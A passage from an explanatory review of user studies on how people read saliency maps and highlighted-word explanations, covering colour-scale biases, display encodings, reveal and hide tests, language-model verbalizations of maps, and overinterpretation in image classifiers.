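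A colour scale can also bias estimates in one direction. In *Measuring the Effects of Scalar and Spherical Colormaps* (2018), participants judged values from colours on tubes that represented brain-scan data. With a rainbow scale whose colours were all equally bright, more than half of the answers were too high across the whole range of values. With several other scales, errors fell about evenly on both sides. If the same happened with a saliency map, viewers using a rainbow scale would tend to overestimate the features' importance scores. A grey scale had the lowest average accuracy, so avoiding colour doesn't solve the problem.

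Most of these experiments let participants concentrate on the display. Jiho Kim, Chinni and colleagues (2026), in *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design*, gave some participants a second task. In the first of two experiments, 195 people each judged 80 versions of the alien-animal chart. About half also had to watch incoming phone messages and "like" any that mentioned a pet. Legends that went against expectations reduced speed and accuracy more among these distracted participants. In the second experiment, which limited viewing time, distracted participants more often gave no answer for charts with such legends. A laboratory test may therefore underestimate the harm of a confusing colour scale for a clinician who consults a saliency map between other tasks.

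### Masks, contours and heatmaps

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) compared three ways to display Grad-CAM maps. A mask shows only the parts of the image that score above a threshold. Contours connect points with equal scores, like the height lines on a hiking map. A heatmap gives every score its own colour, here from dark reds for low scores to bright yellows for high ones.

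The study had 90 participants, 41 of them college students and the rest from an online platform. Each encoding was assigned to 30 people. Each person completed 60 trials. A trial showed a photograph with one object outlined, alongside nine displays of a single saliency map. All nine used the same encoding but different settings, such as the threshold for a mask, the lowest score with a contour line, or the range of scores over which the heatmap's colours changed. Participants selected all the displays, if any, that they thought captured the object. The instructions were to consider whether the highlighted regions covered most of the object, stayed mostly within it and included its most characteristic parts.

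Zhao and colleagues chose imperfect maps because they expected the encoding to matter only when the fit was debatable. To sort the maps, they counted an area as highlighted if it scored above the midpoint between the map's lowest and highest scores. In a third of the trials, the map spilled over the object: the highlighted area covered at least 75 per cent of the object, but at most 25 per cent of the highlighted area lay on it. In another third, the map fell short of the object, covering at most 25 per cent of it, with at least 75 per cent of the highlighted area on the object. The remaining maps partially overlapped the object.

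Participants accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine displays when the map spilled over and 2.41 when it fell short. They accepted more spillover with contours (4.24) and heatmaps (3.90) than with masks (2.63). Zhao and colleagues conclude that people tolerate extra highlighting as long as the object is covered, and that they use the finer information in contours and heatmaps to discount less important areas.

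Acceptance also depended on the overlap score (shared area divided by combined area). As overlap increased, acceptance rose faster for contours and heatmaps than for masks:

| Encoding | Extra displays accepted per full unit of overlap | Extra displays accepted if overlap rises by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contours | 8.53 | 1.7 |
| Heatmap | 7.96 | 1.6 |
| Mask | 4.36 | 0.9 |

The last column shows the effect more realistically, because maps that spill over or fall short can't have an overlap above 0.25 under the study's definitions. The difference between contours and heatmaps was not significant, though participants reported somewhat more mental effort with contours. The encoding also had no significant effect by itself, consistent with the expectation that it matters little when a map misses the object entirely.

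One saliency map of a polar bear shows how encodings can lead to different judgements. A participant who saw it as heatmaps accepted six of the nine, and another who saw it as masks accepted three of the nine. The bear's waist had low scores. It appeared in the heatmaps as a dark band between two bright areas, and the first participant apparently overlooked it. Some of the masks left the waist out, which split the bear in two.

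Participants judged how well a display fit an outlined object, not whether it was true to the model. Zhao and colleagues computed maps for each of the model's five most likely labels, so a map could correctly mark the evidence for a label other than the outlined object's and still look wrong to participants. The researchers acknowledge that a map can fit an object without being true to the model. They give the example of a model that predicts "grass" while its map fits a beagle well enough for the viewer to assume that the model had recognized a beagle.

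Acceptance doesn't measure how accurately people read the scores, because nobody asked participants how important a region looked and the task had no correct answers. Viewers who accept a heatmap despite spillover may even be reading it well, since a map that spills over at the midpoint threshold can still have its highest scores on the object, which the overlap score doesn't measure. The study is stronger evidence that encodings aren't interchangeable. Researchers who turn a map into a mask to compute its overlap with an object are evaluating a different display from the heatmap that users usually see.

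The results come from people with little or unknown background in AI and from one saliency method, which produces coarse, blob-like maps. Zhao and colleagues expect that machine-learning researchers might read the maps differently because they know more about how models behave.

### Which of two concepts mattered more?

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Been Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV, a method that estimates how much a concept such as "striped" influences a model's decisions about a whole class of images. To find out whether saliency maps could convey similar information, they asked viewers a question with a known answer.

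Researchers trained image classifiers on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption printed on it. For one classifier, the caption always named the object. For others, a random word replaced the correct one in some or all of the photographs. The researchers then tested each classifier on photographs without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it was using the picture rather than the caption. For taxis, all the classifiers relied more on the picture, even the one whose training captions were always correct.

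Fifty online workers then looked at saliency maps from either the classifier with perfect captions or the one with random captions. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of the three objects and two saliency methods (integrated gradients and SmoothGrad). In each task, they saw four photographs with their maps, rated from 1 to 10 how important the picture and the caption each were to the model, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

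Workers correctly identified the more important concept from the maps only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If each task counts as one answer, that is about six more correct answers out of 300 than chance would give. In more than half of the conditions, workers either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or rated the wrong one as more important. They were roughly as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one saliency method conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

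The experiment doesn't show whether the scores or the display caused the failure. The display is a plausible cause. A printed word is small and has sharp edges, so a few bright pixels on it could attract more attention than a larger amount of importance spread thinly over a taxi. The fireboat map shows that a display of integrated gradients can hide most of the importance in this way. Been Kim and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by adding up the scores on the picture and on the caption and comparing the totals with the workers' ratings.

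### How people read highlighted words

Text explanations usually colour the words, and readers' judgements of importance depend on more than the colour. Importance should still be easier to read from text, since every word can have a single score and a single colour. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues left text out of their work on displays, reasoning that software can give the reader a number for each word.

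In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from reviews, with each word on a red background of varying intensity. They told the workers that the colours showed which words had mattered to a model that judges whether a review is positive or negative. For one word in each sentence, the workers answered the question "How important (1-7) do you think the word … was to the model?"

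The scores were in fact random and differed for each worker, so long words were no more likely than short ones to have a deep colour. Any tendency to rate long words higher therefore had to come from the readers. Schuff and colleagues collected 7,500 ratings and fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from a sum of curves, one for each factor, and accounts for differences between workers and between sentences.

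They repeated the study with 25 German speakers, who rated words in German sentences for a supposed fact-checking model. A third study, with 60 people, used English reviews again but took the scores from integrated gradients on a real model. The table shows the main factors that affected ratings.

| Factor | Effect on the rating | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
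|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour intensity | Higher for deeper colours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word length | Rises with length, up to about 8 letters in English and 15 in German | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Lower in longer sentences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order in the session | Rises as the session goes on | Yes | Yes | No |
| Score's rank in the sentence | Lower for words that rank lower | Yes | No | Yes |
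| Positive or negative meaning | Higher for emotionally strong words | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Capital letters | Higher for capitalised words | No | Yes | No |

Colour had by far the strongest effect on ratings. In the first study its F statistic, which indicates how strongly the data support an effect, was 729, compared with 4.4 for the score's rank, 4.2 for word length and at most 2.1 for the other significant factors. The workers were therefore mostly reading the colours, with smaller distortions from the other factors. Word length is the best supported of these distortions because its effect appeared in all three studies. Schuff and colleagues attribute it to the larger coloured area behind a longer word, but this doesn't explain why ratings in the first study fell again for words of more than eight letters.

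The workers' comments suggest other reasons. One worker rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they were unsure why punctuation would matter to the model. Another, rating a faintly coloured surname, wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name". Very pale colours apparently looked like no colour, although they stood for low scores rather than zero.

Some of these effects are not errors of perception. Workers had to say how important they thought the word was to the model, so they could see the red correctly and still doubt that a full stop mattered. The effect of emotional words probably also reflects beliefs about which words matter. Judging a word by its rank within the sentence can be sensible too, because software often rescales each map separately, so the same colour can represent different scores in different maps.

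Neighboring words also affect how important a word looks to people reading the map. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) studied maps that score words such as "New" and "York" separately. They used the same rating question with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking model. Sixty-four people saw random scores, and 36 saw SHAP values (approximate Shapley values) from a real model.

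With random scores, the rating of a medium-scoring word moved towards the score of the word on its left if the two formed a common phrase. For example, a deeply coloured "New" would make a moderately coloured "York" seem more important. But higher-scoring neighbours that didn't form a phrase with the word made it seem less important. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that readers treat a phrase as a unit but compare unrelated words with each other.

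The evidence for neighbour effects is weaker than for word length. The effect of unrelated words on the left was clear (p = 0.002), but the effects of left neighbours in a phrase (p = 0.038) and unrelated right neighbours (p = 0.049) were just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Right neighbours in a phrase had no significant effect. With SHAP values, it was instead the right neighbours in a phrase that influenced ratings. Jacovi and colleagues found that the results for random scores held up under other definitions of a phrase, and they describe the study as a "proof of existence" for English-speaking lay readers. They also confirmed the earlier effects of word length, order in the session and capital letters with both random scores and SHAP values, but the effect of rank did not reappear with random scores.

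### Correcting the display

If word length biases readers because longer words have more colour behind them, a display that gives every word the same space should remove the bias. In their third study, Schuff and colleagues tested this with bar charts, which show each word's score as the height of a bar. Participants saw 50 sentences with bars, 50 with the original colours and 50 with colours adjusted to offset the expected biases. To adjust the colours, the researchers used the statistical model from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate. They then made the colour paler behind overrated words and deeper behind underrated ones, and repeated this until the predicted bias had shrunk.

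Bar charts almost eliminated the effect of word length, which supports the explanation based on coloured area. The adjusted colours removed the drift in ratings over the session but introduced a new distortion by word length. Neither display fixed most of the other biases. Schuff and colleagues expected bars, which have a visible minimum and maximum, to stop people from judging words relative to the rest of the sentence, but the effect of rank remained.

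Adjusting the colours can also give two words with the same score different colours, which would mislead a reader who wasn't prone to the bias. The adjustment relies on predictions for an average reader, but Schuff and colleagues suspect that biases from personal beliefs vary too much between people for a single correction. They suggest estimating these biases for each reader.

Another approach is to describe the map in words. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, compared heatmaps with two kinds of description. One filled fixed sentence templates with the highest-scoring words and phrases. For the other, they gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the text with a score after each word and asked it to explain the map. They also tested key words from a separate extraction system. The explanations were for BERT, a language model that sorted film reviews into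 positive and negative and news articles into four topics. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics each saw 340 explanations with the original texts. They guessed BERT's answer and rated how easy the explanation was to understand from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Correct guesses, films | Correct guesses, news | Ease, films | Ease, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 79.8% | 4.35 | 5.02 |
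| Extracted key words | 85.9% | not tested | 4.00 | not tested |
| Template description | 87.5% | 79.5% | 4.67 | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 description | 94.1% | 77.6% | 5.88 | 5.77 |

Participants found the GPT-3.5 descriptions clearly easiest to understand. For films, these descriptions also led to more correct guesses of BERT's answer than heatmaps did, but for news they led to the fewest. The template descriptions were slightly easier to understand than heatmaps for films and slightly harder for news, and didn't improve guesses for either. Since participants could read the original texts, they could often have guessed BERT's answer without any explanation. On film reviews that BERT had misjudged, which are a harder test, accuracy fell to 74 per cent with heatmaps and 85 per cent with GPT-3.5 descriptions.

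The GPT-3.5 descriptions sometimes misrepresented the map. One description named "group" and "growth" as important when they had some of the lowest scores. Another changed "good premise" to "bad premise". GPT-3.5 interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5 per cent of the film reviews, apparently because it confused negative scores with negative opinions. Newer language models may make fewer such mistakes.

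GPT-3.5 also added material that no saliency map contains. In 90 per cent of the news descriptions and 47.5 per cent of the film descriptions, it mentioned associations, such as a link between certain words and positive emotions. These associations probably made the descriptions easier to follow, but they are GPT-3.5's guesses about why the words matter and give no information about BERT. The template descriptions don't have this problem because they report only words and phrases selected by their saliency scores.

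Participants didn't have to say how important a particular word was, so the study doesn't show whether descriptions convey importance more accurately than colours do. Both kinds of description also leave out most words, and usually the exact scores. Eight participants filled in a questionnaire afterwards and showed little interest in the scores. Asked whether numeric scores in the descriptions were or would be useful, they gave average ratings of 2.4 for GPT-3.5 and 2.6 for the templates, on a scale from 1 to 5.

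## Can people recognise an image from its highlighted parts alone?

A viewer may read a saliency map's colours correctly and still not recognise the highlighted patch. Reveal and hide tests check for this by using the map to mask the image. In a reveal test, people see only the highlighted parts of an image and must say what it shows. In a hide test, they see everything except those parts. Both tests have right answers, so the results don't depend on viewers' opinions of the map.

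A reveal test goes as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map for a photograph and its label.
2. Rank the pixels by saliency and keep a fixed share of the image, such as the top 5 per cent.
3. Cover everything else with a plain colour such as black.
4. Show the resulting cut-out to a viewer and ask what it depicts. The viewer may have to name the object, pick it from a list or say whether a given label fits.
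5. Record whether the answer is right and how long it took.
6. Repeat with other saliency methods, keeping the same share of the image visible.

The share has to be fixed because people recognise more when they see more. If researchers instead kept every pixel above a certain score, a method that gives high scores to large areas would have an unfair advantage. But a fixed-size mask discards the score values. Maps A and B in the earlier worked example rank the cells in the same order, so they produce identical cut-outs at every size. A reveal test can therefore show whether people recognise an image from its highlighted parts, but not whether they read the importance of each part correctly.

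A hide test covers the highest-ranked parts of an image and leaves the rest visible, so a map scores better when people make more mistakes. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) used one to compare the saliency methods LIME and BayesLIME. LIME alters an image many times and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses, and BayesLIME also estimates how uncertain the explanation is. For each of 15 handwritten digits, the researchers generated several explanations per method and kept the one rated best by the method's own quality measure. They hid the most important features and asked 31 students and researchers with a background in computer science to guess the digit. The participants were wrong 30.7 per cent of the time with BayesLIME and 25.7 per cent with LIME (one-tailed p = 0.028).

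The participants still read about seven in ten digits correctly with the supposedly most important features hidden. The remaining strokes are often enough to identify a digit, just as either eye is enough to recognise the owl in the earlier example. A hide test also assumes that people and the classifier rely on the same strokes. If the classifier used a detail that people ignore, hiding it would not affect them, and a correct map would fail the test.

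### Scenes with 95 per cent covered

Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, ran reveal tests on 60 photographs, with only 5 per cent of each visible. The photographs showed objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields), with ten photographs in each of the six categories.

Each photograph yielded four cut-outs. Two came from Grad-CAM and XRAI, applied to a ResNet-152 network that distinguishes 365 kinds of scene. Both methods highlight connected regions, which people had recognised more accurately than scattered pixels in an earlier crowdsourced test. The other two came from 25 participants in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023). An eye tracker had recorded where they looked while they classified the full photographs, and they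 had also outlined the area they considered most relevant. Müller and colleagues added up the gaze recordings and the drawings separately across the group, and kept the 5 per cent of each photograph with the highest totals.

In the first experiment, 24 new participants saw a word such as "desert" for one second, followed by a cut-out, and pressed one of two keys to indicate whether they matched. Half of the pairs did. Participants made errors on 13.2 per cent of XRAI cut-outs, 9.5 per cent of Grad-CAM cut-outs, 7.1 per cent of cut-outs of drawn areas and 6.0 per cent of gaze cut-outs, which showed areas that people had looked at. They also took longest with XRAI, at 1,104 milliseconds, compared with 936 to 968 for the others. Grad-CAM's error rate differed significantly only from that of the gaze cut-outs.

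The mismatched words in this experiment could come from any of the other five classes, which made some trials too easy. Someone who saw a dark square could reject "desert" without knowing that the square was a computer monitor. In the second experiment, with another 24 people, a mismatched word always named the most similar class, so a lighthouse appeared only after "lighthouse" or "windmill". Error rates rose to 14.4 per cent for XRAI, 12.0 for Grad-CAM, 7.8 for drawings and 7.7 for gaze. Guesses are right half the time, so an error rate of 14.4 per cent could mean that viewers failed to recognise more than a quarter of the XRAI cut-outs.

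In a third experiment, 32 of the participants saw every cut-out again next to its correct label and rated from 1 to 10 how well it depicted the class.

| Scene | Source of cut-out | Errors, first experiment | Errors, second experiment | Response time, second experiment | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Gaze | 3.1% | 4.0% | 900 ms | 9.4 |
| Objects | Drawing | 4.2% | 4.2% | 828 ms | 9.7 |
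| Objects | Grad-CAM | 11.9% | 15.0% | 1,059 ms | 6.7 |
| Objects | XRAI | 9.2% | 7.5% | 947 ms | 8.6 |
| Indoor scenes | Gaze | 4.9% | 6.2% | 1,026 ms | 7.0 |
| Indoor scenes | Drawing | 4.9% | 9.0% | 995 ms | 6.8 |
| Indoor scenes | Grad-CAM | 5.4% | 6.0% | 976 ms | 7.2 |
| Indoor scenes | XRAI | 12.5% | 16.2% | 1,292 ms | 4.5 |
| Landscapes | Gaze | 10.0% | 12.9% | 1,014 ms | 7.2 |
| Landscapes | Drawing | 12.1% | 10.4% | 947 ms | 7.0 |
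| Landscapes | Grad-CAM | 11.3% | 15.0% | 1,002 ms | 7.0 |
| Landscapes | XRAI | 17.9% | 19.4% | 1,088 ms | 5.7 |

Which saliency method does better depends on the kind of scene, so the choice of test images can change the ranking. In the second experiment, participants made twice as many errors with Grad-CAM as with XRAI on photographs of single objects, but nearly three times as many with XRAI as with Grad-CAM on indoor scenes. XRAI also did worse on landscapes, though its error rate there differed significantly only from those of the human cut-outs.

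Müller and colleagues examined the cut-outs to explain the results. Grad-CAM often showed the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill but left out the top, where the two differ. XRAI builds its maps from whole regions, and in images of rooms it tended to pick regions with clear edges, such as chair seats, table legs, windows and blank monitors. These occur in both offices and dining rooms. Grad-CAM more often showed the dishes on a dining table. In images of wheat fields, XRAI sometimes highlighted a tree.

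These explanations fit the error rates, but they come from inspecting very few images after the results were known. On objects, only two photographs account for XRAI's shortfall against the human cut-outs. Lighthouses and windmills are also unusual in having their most distinctive part at the top, and Müller and colleagues accept that Grad-CAM might have done better with other objects.

The ratings followed the same pattern as the errors and showed clearer differences between the methods. But the ratings are weaker evidence of recognition, because the raters knew the right label and had already seen all the cut-outs. They judged how typical a patch was of its class, which is easier than working out what it shows.

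### The same cut-outs, shown to the network

The cut-outs that people recognised best show what 25 people looked at or outlined, so they contain no information about the network. A high score in a reveal test therefore shows that a region is informative to people, but not that the model used it or used it the way people do.

Müller and colleagues also gave the cut-outs to the ResNet, with the hidden pixels set to black, and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five most likely. For objects, the network got 16 of the 20 drawn cut-outs right, 10 of the XRAI ones, 7 of the gaze ones and 6 of the Grad-CAM ones. For landscapes, it got 3 drawn cut-outs right, 3 from Grad-CAM, 1 from gaze and none from XRAI. It got no indoor scenes right with any method, although people had made errors on only 6 per cent of the indoor Grad-CAM cut-outs.

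Müller and colleagues conclude that the results for people and the network largely agreed, since both did better with XRAI on objects and with Grad-CAM on landscapes. This agreement rests on small numbers, ten photographs against six for objects and three against none for landscapes. It also doesn't extend to indoor scenes. People found XRAI's indoor cut-outs the hardest to recognise, but when the researchers enlarged the visible area, the network's results on these cut-outs overtook those on all the others at about 25 per cent of the image. Above 30 per cent, the network had the right class in its top five for about nine in ten of them.

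XRAI may therefore have correctly identified what the network used in those rooms. If so, its lower score on the reveal test reflects the network's behaviour rather than an error in XRAI. The data are not enough to tell, because nobody showed people the larger cut-outs. Müller and colleagues suggest that future studies uncover images in steps for people, as they did for the network.

The network's results differed most from the viewers' on the cut-outs made from human drawings and gaze. People did almost equally well with both, while the network did far better with drawings. For objects, it also did better with drawings than with cut-outs made from its own saliency maps. Gaze cut-outs are often several separate blobs, and Müller and colleagues suspect that the fragments and their sharp edges, which people could ignore, interfered with the network's recognition. They propose testing this by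 fading the image out gradually instead of cutting it. If they are right, the network's low scores are partly due to the mask, a problem the deletion test shares.

These experiments also do not show that saliency maps are useful. A photograph that is 95 per cent covered is harder to classify than the whole photograph without an explanation. Müller and colleagues describe their work as basic research into what information a map selects, and they did not compare the cut-outs with uncovered photographs.

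### Parts chosen by people and parts chosen by networks

An earlier study, *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2019), seems to contradict the finding that people do best with human-chosen areas. The researchers divided 300 ImageNet photographs into 50 segments each. Online workers saw a photograph with its label and clicked on the segments that helped them identify the object, starting with the most important. The researchers combined the choices of five workers per photograph into one ranking. They also ranked the segments by their SHAP values for three networks (VGG19, Inception-V3 and Inception-ResNet-V2).

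A second group of 309 workers then saw the segments one at a time, in the order of one of the rankings. They could type up to three guesses after each new segment and earned a small bonus for needing the fewest segments. If they had not guessed correctly after 25 segments, the whole photograph appeared. Zhang and colleagues classed the photographs as easy or difficult based on the workers' ratings.

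| Ranking from | Segments needed, easy | Segments needed, difficult | Images recognised within five segments | Images recognised in total | Time, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 8.7 | 14.3 | 62 | 222 | 82 s |
| People | 9.6 | 14.6 | 33 | 217 | 120 s |
| Inception-V3 | 10.7 | 15.5 | 21 | 236 | 86 s |
| VGG19 | 13.1 | 15.8 | 16 | 244 | 91 s |

Viewers in this study needed fewer segments to recognise an image with Inception-ResNet-V2's ranking than with the human one, but more with the rankings from the other two networks. Inception-ResNet-V2's advantage was significant only for easy images. For difficult images, the median was lower with the human ranking (13.9 segments, compared with 15.0). Müller and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people recognise images more easily from areas chosen by a model than from areas chosen by other people, but that was true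 of only one of the three networks.

However, the human ranking led to the fewest recognised images in total, and on easy images viewers took about half a minute longer with it than with any network's ranking. The segment counts also make rankings that fail on hard images look better than they are, because the counts include only images that viewers recognised. VGG19's ranking was the slowest to reveal useful parts but eventually led to the most correct answers.

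Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of the human ranking to missing context. When workers were asked which segments identify a kimono, they clicked on the garment itself. The networks also ranked the wearers' faces and hands highly, and a patch of patterned cloth is much easier to identify next to a face. The workers had left out such clues although the instructions encouraged them to include context. The human choice worked better for a photograph of a boathouse, where workers chose the building while the networks tended to choose sky, river and grass.

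Much of the conflict between the two studies probably comes from how the researchers collected the human choices. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* points out that ranking ready-made segments pushes people to start with all the parts that belong to the object. They may do this even when they use the surroundings to recognise it, because they choose segments deliberately but recognise objects mostly without deliberation. Gaze recordings don't depend on people knowing which parts of an image they use, and in Müller and colleagues' photographs both the areas people looked at and the drawn areas included plenty of context.

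However, people also chose the drawn areas deliberately, and viewers recognised images from them about as well as from the gaze areas, so choosing by hand can't be the whole problem. Ranking dozens of fragments may work less well than drawing one outline, because an outline can include an object's surroundings without anyone having to decide whether a piece of sky matters more than a piece of roof.

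The viewers' tasks also differed. Müller and colleagues' participants saw a label first and only had to confirm or reject it. Most could do this from 5 per cent of the image, equivalent to two or three of Zhang and colleagues' segments. People who had to name the object needed nine or ten segments even for easy images. Context should matter more for naming than for confirming, because someone who has just read "kimono" can look for patterned cloth. No experiment has yet tried both kinds of human choice on the same photographs with the same task, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

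### Which object is the map for?

When a photograph contains one main object, a map can pass a reveal test even if it doesn't depend on the label. Identification tests prevent this by using photographs with two objects and having people say which one the map is for. Selvaraju and colleagues' naming test of Guided Grad-CAM did this with 90 image-label pairs and nine answers for each picture.

The workers also saw pictures made by deconvolution, an older method related to guided backpropagation that produces less attractive pictures with more visual artefacts. They identified the correct label 53 per cent of the time with deconvolution alone, compared with 44 per cent for guided backpropagation. Combining deconvolution with Grad-CAM raised their accuracy to 61 per cent, the same as for Guided Grad-CAM.

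*Disentangling Hallucinations* applied an identification test to models that link images with text, including CLIP and SigLIP, and to the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. Each saliency map was generated for a word rather than for one of a fixed set of classes, and the maps often highlighted objects that the word didn't name. For example, the maps for "sheep" highlighted the animals in a photograph of a horse and a dog.

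The paper traces the problem to the way these models represent words. Each word is a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction, and related words point in similar directions. For a saliency method that is linear in the word's vector,

map for "sheep" = c × map for "dog" + remainder,

where c is the cosine similarity of the two words, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Across all pairs of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, c averaged 0.59 in the model tested. A map for one animal therefore contains a sizeable copy of the map for another. The paper's remedy is to subtract from the word's vector whatever it shares with a set of related words, and to compute the map from what is left.

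The study's 200 participants saw saliency maps for 50 photographs. Five saliency methods produced the maps, with and without this correction. Participants could also answer "None of them". The correction made their answers significantly more accurate (F = 149.8, p < 0.001), and the choice of saliency method also mattered (F = 87.1). Participants were more confident with corrected maps and, once they knew the right answer, rated those maps as more helpful for understanding it.

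Viewers can therefore tell more easily which object a corrected map is for, but the map may be less faithful to the model. The model's score for "dog" still uses the full vector, including the part it shares with "horse". If that part makes the model respond to the horse, an uncorrected map that highlights the horse is accurate.

### Recognition and preference in newer tests

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, combined a reveal test with a vote. Their method divides an image into shapes, such as the circle of a clock face, and computes a Shapley value for each. They compared it with Grad-CAM and two other Shapley-value methods, ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP, on 150 ImageNet photographs.

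The 43 participants each saw 20 cut-outs, five from each method, with the heatmap alongside. They picked the object from four options or answered "Not sure". To keep the comparison fair, the researchers revealed MorphoSHAP's most important shape and an equal area of top-ranked pixels from each of the other maps. Afterwards, participants saw the full photograph, the label and all four methods' heatmaps, and chose the one or two heatmaps that explained the label best.

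| Method | Objects recognised | Share of votes for best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | not reported |

People recognised objects at least as well with Grad-CAM as with MorphoSHAP, but voted for MorphoSHAP four times as often. The two-point difference in recognition amounts to about five answers per method, so it may be due to chance, but the difference in votes is far too large to be. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe MorphoSHAP as the least demanding method because it had the shortest median response time, 6.78 seconds, but they found no statistically significant difference in time between the methods.

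The two tasks showed people different things, which may explain the gap. In the reveal test, the mask trimmed every map to the same area, so Grad-CAM's broad blobs were not a disadvantage. The vote used complete heatmaps, and participants were told to avoid highlights too broad to be informative, which counted against Grad-CAM. Neither result shows which map best reflects the model. Grad-CAM had the most recognisable cut-outs but the lowest insertion score of the four on ImageNet (0.685, against 0.876 for MorphoSHAP).

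Vision transformers pose a further problem for reveal tests. These networks divide an image into patches, and each patch's internal representation takes in content from the other patches. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) found that masking the pixels of a competing method's top-ranked region often left that region's importance almost unchanged, because its representation still drew on the rest of the image. A cut-out shows only the region's own pixels, so a viewer may fail to recognise it because the evidence the network used was elsewhere in the photograph.

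The paper proposes explanations built from separate parts, such as a bird's head or wings, whose importance does fall when their pixels disappear. In a pilot study, 33 people saw explanations of a vision transformer's decisions about birds and chose the species from four candidates. The researchers recorded how often participants picked the true species and the species the network had predicted, and analysed the network's correct and incorrect predictions separately. When the network is wrong, participants who pick its answer may have seen what misled it, but an ordinary reveal test counts only recognising the true species as a success. The study had 99 trials per method, so a result near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

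## What happens when the model relies on something people cannot see?

A reveal test assumes that people can make sense of the evidence a model uses. When they can't, a faithful map fails the test. Suppose a classifier recognises ships by the colours of forty scattered pixels of sea and sky. A map that marks these pixels is correct and may even be minimal, but people who see only those pixels won't recognise a ship. They would easily recognise one from a map that outlines the hull, even though the classifier doesn't use the hull.

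VGG-16 relied on something people cannot see when it labelled the photograph of a cat and a dog "airliner", but researchers had altered the photograph to mislead the network. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found the same problem in unaltered photographs. They call it overinterpretation, which occurs when parts of an image that mean nothing to people give a classifier strong evidence for a class.

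### Finding the pixels that are enough

The researchers applied their sufficient input subsets method to photographs that a network classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. The method masks pixels one by one, least important first, and then restores the last ones masked until the network's confidence is back to at least 99 per cent. To choose each pixel to mask, it has to try masking every remaining one.

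The restored pixels form one sufficient input subset. The original procedure of Carter and colleagues then masks this subset and searches the rest of the image for another. It repeats these steps until the remaining pixels can no longer reach the threshold, so masking all the subsets together always changes the model's decision.

The search starts from the full image and removes pixels because pixels can matter jointly. If two pixels raise the confidence only in combination, a search that adds pixels one at a time can miss both, since adding either one alone has no effect. A search that removes pixels tends to keep both, since removing either one lowers the confidence. The search also continues after the confidence first drops below the threshold, because the confidence may recover as more pixels are removed.

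One search takes about half a million runs of the network for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has only 32 by 32 pixels, and would take about four billion for an ImageNet photograph. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore used gradients to rank all the remaining pixels at once and masked 100 at a time. The resulting subsets are still sufficient, but may be larger than necessary.

### Five per cent of the pixels

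On CIFAR-10, the subsets averaged between 2.2 and 2.5 per cent of the image, or about 25 pixels. To compare networks and people on equal terms, Carter and colleagues kept the last 5 per cent of pixels remaining in the search, about 51 per photograph, and replaced the rest with a constant. They also trained new networks on these masked photographs and repeated the tests with randomly chosen pixels.

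| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | Whole photographs | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Whole photographs | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Whole photographs | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

Networks trained on whole photographs were almost as accurate when given only the selected pixels. This is partly because the method chose pixels that preserved each network's original prediction, right or wrong, but it is still surprising that so few pixels were enough. The networks' confidence was also slightly higher than on whole photographs, by 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points on average.

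Four volunteers then tried the same task on 100 photographs that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99 per cent confidence. They chose among the ten CIFAR-10 classes, first with 5 per cent of the pixels visible, then 30 and then 50. They were right 19.2, 40.0 and 68.2 per cent of the time. People get about 94 per cent right on whole photographs, and guessing would get 10 per cent right. Carter and colleagues suspect that the volunteers beat chance with 5 per cent of the pixels because of colour, since blue suggests an aeroplane, a ship or a bird.

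Four people are a small sample, but their scores at 5 per cent were similar (standard deviation 4.8 points), and testing more people is unlikely to close a gap of more than 70 points. It is less clear that the selected pixels caused the difficulty. People still missed almost a third of the photographs with half the pixels visible, so the scattered masking probably makes recognition hard whatever the pixels contain. Müller and colleagues' viewers did far better with 5 per cent of a photograph, but they saw connected regions of larger images and only had to confirm or reject a label. Showing people the same number of randomly chosen pixels would have helped to separate the effect of the selection from that of the masking.

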